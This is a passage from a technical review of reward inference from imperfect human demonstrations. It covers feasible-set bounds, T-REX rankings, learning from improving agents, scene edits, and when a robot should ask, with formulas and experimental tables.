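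The network also worked with demonstrators who were consistently wrong. When they circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the goal, the robot scored 0.78 at picking and placing, and 0.93 when it only had to reach the goal. Such errors reduce performance less than random ones because the network can learn to reverse them.

Training took 1,280 tasks with 100 demonstrations of each gesture and 10,000 labelled states per task. Pick-and-place performance fell sharply with less data:

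| Number of tasks | 100 labelled states per task | 10,000 labelled states per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 320 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 80 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

(These scores are for the demonstrators who circled the wrong point.)

Most failures came from gaps in the labelled states. A robot that maximises the inferred reward may enter states that the labels didn't cover, where the network can wrongly predict a high reward. In pick-and-place, the network's limited capacity was also a problem. Training reduced the overall error by fitting the large reward for success at the expense of the small rewards for grasping, so some robots never picked up the object. An imitation method can guard against such errors by keeping the robot close to the demonstrations, but that doesn't help when the demonstrations are wrong. *Supervised Reward Inference* suggests keeping the robot close to the labelled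 states, or labelling the states it visits and training again.

A variant that predicted the right action instead of the reward needed far less data. With 80 tasks and 100 labels per task, it scored 0.70 and the reward network scored 0.02. The reward network did worse because small errors in a reward can completely change which behaviour is best. But the variant's training labels have to come from someone who already knows the right actions, and its predictions become useless if the dynamics change.

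A more basic limitation is that new people have to behave like those in the training data. A network trained on people who point away from the goal will send the robot the wrong way when someone points towards the goal. In these experiments, scripted programs produced both the training and test gestures, so they matched by construction.

The known rewards came from the simulator, but a household version would need many homes whose owners' rewards were already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* mentions ratings, comparisons and facial expressions as possible substitutes, but leaves the problem open.

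### Bounding the shortfall

An observer who has no examples of a person's mistakes may still know roughly how much reward the person loses by making them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use this knowledge to limit what the reward function could be.

They describe each demonstrator by an occupancy measure, the share of time that the demonstrator spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less:

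$$d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\Big].$$

Multiplying these shares by the rewards and adding them up gives the demonstrator's average reward, $r^\top d$. The shortfall is the difference between this and the best achievable average:

$$\text{SubOpt}(r, d) = \max_{d'}\, r^\top d' - r^\top d.$$

A demonstrator is $\epsilon$-suboptimal if it falls short of optimal by at most $\epsilon$. For each demonstrator $k$, the observer sets a bound $\epsilon_k$ and keeps only the rewards under which that demonstrator's shortfall is at most $\epsilon_k$. The feasible reward set contains the rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's bound, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

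Suppose Alice and her flatmate share the same reward and have to pass a vase and a clean rug. Going round either one reduces the reward by 1, breaking the vase reduces it by $v$, and muddying the rug reduces it by $m$. The true values of $v$ and $m$ are both 3. Alice always goes round the vase but steps on the rug in 20% of crossings, so her average reward is 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4 below optimal. Her flatmate always goes round the rug but breaks the vase in 20% of crossings, so her flatmate's average is also 0.4 below optimal. The observer correctly declares 0.4 as the bound on how far each demonstrator falls below optimal.

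| Who the observer watches | Possible values of v | Possible values of m |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 or more | 0.5 to 3 |
| Her flatmate | 0.5 to 3 | 0.6 or more |
| Both | 0.6 to 3 | 0.6 to 3 |

If $v$ were below 0.6, Alice's detours round the vase would waste more than 0.4. She never breaks the vase, so only her flatmate's behaviour sets an upper limit on $v$. If $v$ were above 3, the flatmate would lose more than 0.4 on average by breaking it. Under every reward that satisfies both bounds, a robot that goes round both obstacles falls at most 0.44 short of the best possible result, so the observer has found nearly optimal behaviour that neither person showed.

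### Two guarantees and two tests

Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about how well this works. Both assume that the declared bounds are large enough to keep the true reward in the set. They measure the remaining error as a gap, the largest shortfall of the truly optimal behaviour $d^*$ under any reward still in the set. They scale rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1.

One guarantee applies when the demonstrators, or some weighted average of them, come close to optimal behaviour:

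$$\text{gap} \le \min_{(d,\, \epsilon)} \big\{ \lVert d - d^* \rVert_1 + \epsilon \big\}.$$

The minimum is over weighted averages of the demonstrators and their bounds. If some average differs from $d^*$ by a total of 0.1 and has a bound of 0.05, the gap is at most 0.15.

The other guarantee doesn't require anyone to be nearly optimal. Take a wrong reward $\tilde r$ under which $d^*$ falls more than $\delta$ short, and a reward $r'$ under which $d^*$ is optimal. For any demonstrator $k$,

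$$\text{SubOpt}(\tilde r, d_k) = \text{SubOpt}(\tilde r, d^*) + (\tilde r - r')^\top (d^* - d_k) + \text{SubOpt}(r', d_k).$$

Suppose changing the reward from $r'$ to $\tilde r$ favours the optimal behaviour at least as much as it favours demonstrator $k$, and demonstrator $k$'s shortfall under $r'$ is within $\delta$ of its declared bound $\epsilon_k$. The right-hand side is then greater than $\delta + 0 + (\epsilon_k - \delta) = \epsilon_k$, so demonstrator $k$ rules out $\tilde r$. If every such wrong reward is ruled out by at least one demonstrator, the gap is at most $\delta$. The demonstrators can all be poor, but their behaviour must be varied enough and their bounds nearly exact.

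A constant reward always satisfies the bounds, because it makes all behaviour equally good. To avoid choosing it, Kim and colleagues pick the feasible reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy known to be worse.

The experiments used 20 × 20 grids with 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts. In one test, each added demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, a different one for each, so no demonstrator was close to optimal. The table shows how far the truly optimal behaviour falls short under the inferred reward.

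| Demonstrators | Feasible set, 1 demonstrator | Feasible set, 20 | Maximum entropy, 1 | Maximum entropy, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly knowledgeable | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum-entropy method fits one reward to all the demonstrators' behaviour, so a mistake that most of them make looks like a preference. With the feasible set, demonstrators who make that mistake don't outweigh those who avoid it, even if they are the majority.

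Another test used a small language model and arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to calculation tools. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers measured how often the trained model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. With the feasible-set method, this rate rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than guessing. The baseline probably helped a great deal here. It wrote "unknown" for every tool, so the demonstrators differed from it only where they were right.

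These tests used recorded actions, but the constraints can sometimes be applied without them. If the reward depends only on the state, a demonstrator's average reward depends only on the share of time spent in each state. An observer can estimate these shares from video and use the dynamics to calculate the best achievable average. A single photograph isn't enough, because it doesn't show how the demonstrator divided its time.

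### Where the bounds would come from

Kim and colleagues set every bound to 0.1 in their experiments instead of measuring anyone's shortfall. When the true values are unknown, they suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance on separate data. But to judge that performance, the observer needs some independent evidence of what people want.

The choice of bound can determine what the observer concludes. If the observer of Alice and her flatmate sets it at 0.1 instead of 0.4, the possible values of $v$ and $m$ run from 0.9 to 1.5. This range excludes the true value of 3, and the observer gets no warning because many other rewards still fit. With a bound of 2, the values run from −1 to 11, so the observer can't tell whether the two dislike broken vases.

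An accurate bound prevents one of the worst errors described earlier. The Alice who never noticed the direct path doesn't care about the vase, so each detour wastes 1. If the observer sets a bound of 1, $v = 0$ remains possible however many detours she makes. But to choose that bound, the observer has to suspect that Alice has missed something.

People could supply bounds through satisfaction ratings like those from the simulated kitchens and living rooms, but the observer would still have to convert the ratings into units of reward.

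### Ranking better and worse attempts

It is often easier to say which of two attempts was better than to say how far either fell short. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use such rankings in a method called T-REX. It trains a network to score states so that better-ranked trajectories get higher totals. If $J_i$ and $J_j$ are the totals for two trajectories, the model assumes that a person ranks $j$ above $i$ with probability

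$$P(j \text{ above } i) = \frac{e^{J_j}}{e^{J_i} + e^{J_j}}.$$

Alice could compare two films, each showing her crossing the room five times. In one she makes five detours, for a total of −5. In the other she makes four detours and breaks the vase, for a total of $-4 + w$. She would choose the film without the breakage as better with probability 88% if $w = -3$ and 27% if $w = 0$. That choice would favour $w = -3$ by 3.3 to 1, even if she usually walks into the vase. The observer must still assume that she can recognise good behaviour, but no longer that she acts well.

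T-REX needs no recorded actions, and it learns the reward without knowing the dynamics or solving a planning problem. It compares short clips of the demonstrations, so that a few demonstrations provide enough training examples. In simulated robot tasks, the demonstrations came from a policy at different stages of training and were ranked by their true reward. Across these tasks and several Atari games, the learned policy often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. The method also tolerated substantial errors in the rankings.

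*TROFI* (2025) reduces the labelling further by ranking only some of the trajectories in an existing dataset. It learns a reward from these and uses it to score the rest. Another variant, D-REX, produces its own rankings by copying the demonstrator's policy, adding different amounts of noise, and assuming that noisier behaviour is worse. Copying the policy normally requires recorded actions.

Kim and colleagues object that rankings don't help when demonstrators are equally good but at different things, like the people who each knew one portal, and that the existing theory guarantees the learner will improve on the demonstrators but not that it will recover the right rewards. They construct a case with a good, a mediocre and a bad action. One person takes the good action, two others almost always take the mediocre one, and all three rank above a fourth person, who takes the bad one. Since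 most comparisons favour the mediocre action, the ranking method gives it all the reward.

This example leaves out the most useful comparison, between the good action and the mediocre one. If the observer also learns that the first person outperformed the other two, the method gives all the reward to the good action. So the example shows a problem with incomplete rankings more than with rankings in general. Kim and colleagues also report that a ranking method did worse than both other methods on their grids, but they give no figures.

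### Watching someone improve

The order of a demonstrator's attempts can sometimes replace a ranking of them. If Alice is learning her way around a new house, her later attempts will usually be better than her earlier ones. Brown and colleagues found that T-REX could learn good policies by treating the order of a novice's attempts as a noisy ranking.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* works out what an observer can learn from such a person in theory. It assumes the person is a no-regret learner, whose total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step approaches zero. For example, if the total shortfall after $T$ steps is at most $\sqrt{T}$, the average is at most 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000.

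An observer of this learner can find good behaviour by treating the learner's latest action in each state as the best one. In total, an observer who does this loses at most slightly more reward than the learner lost. But no algorithm is guaranteed to recover the full reward. Once Alice has settled on going round the vase, she may never again show whether a broken vase would reduce her reward a little or a lot.

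If her choices instead become Boltzmann-rational as she learns, her continuing mistakes reveal the missing information. The observer can then recover the values of her actions by matching how often she takes each one, if they know $\beta$ and fix the overall level of the values. Both results require a record of her actions.

### Changing the scene

All these methods still involve interpreting behaviour that could have several causes, such as Alice's detour round the vase. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes a way to collect evidence with fewer possible explanations. A robot repeats a movement exactly while a person rearranges the scene until the movement becomes acceptable. If Alice moves only the vase, the observer can rule out explanations based on the robot's path, because it hasn't changed.

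The usual alternative is to push the robot itself. Someone who drags a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these could have been what the person intended. Pushing the arm also cannot express a preference that concerns only objects, such as keeping a cup away from the laptop.

The method learns from traces, which are sequences of states, without actions, that run from a bad arrangement to an acceptable one. It trains a network to produce a number that falls along each trace, and uses that number as a feature of the reward. In the most informative test, a cup stood beside a laptop, but only the laptop mattered. When trained on corrections to the robot's path, every version of the network wrongly marked the area around both objects as bad. When trained on edits that moved the laptop, the version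 with hand-written spatial relations learned nearly the right feature, while two versions that learned the relations marked too wide an area.

The results show that edits can separate two explanations when the edits are correct. Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and have not yet tested how other people would edit a scene. An ordinary person might move a vase to dust it, or move the wrong object. The observer still has to assume that edits are improvements, but that assumption is safer for a deliberate edit than for a whole day's behaviour. The method learns which features matter, but not yet how much they matter. To learn that, Ngui and colleagues plan to use edits that stop exactly where a scene becomes acceptable.

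### Asking when the rewards conflict

The robot can also ask Alice, most obviously when the reward it has inferred disagrees with the one it was given.

Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on how uncertain the robot is. Suppose the detour around the vase earns the robot 1 less in specified reward than the straight path through it. The robot thinks it equally likely that a broken vase is worth −3 or 0 to Alice. If it can't ask, it should take the detour, because walking through would lose 1.5 on average rather than 1. If it asks and gets a reliable answer, it takes the detour only when she minds, for an average loss of 0.5. The answer is therefore worth 0.5, or 0.35 if Alice's answer is right only 90% of the time.

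To make this calculation, the robot needs a probability for each reward, but most methods for complex tasks return only one reward. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) extends T-REX to produce a range of rewards. The method first learns features, then scores each set of weights on those features by how well it explains the rankings. This avoids the repeated planning of ordinary Bayesian IRL, and the method can draw 100,000 candidate rewards in five minutes on a laptop. It also uses the candidates to estimate how badly a policy might do, which can help reveal policies that exploit errors in the inferred reward.

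A robot with the wrong behavioural model may calculate that asking has little value. The observer that was wrongly 99.7% confident that Alice minded about the vase would value an answer at only 0.003, so the robot would keep taking the detour without asking. A rule that makes the robot ask whenever the two rewards recommend different actions would catch this mistake, but it would also lead to some unnecessary questions.
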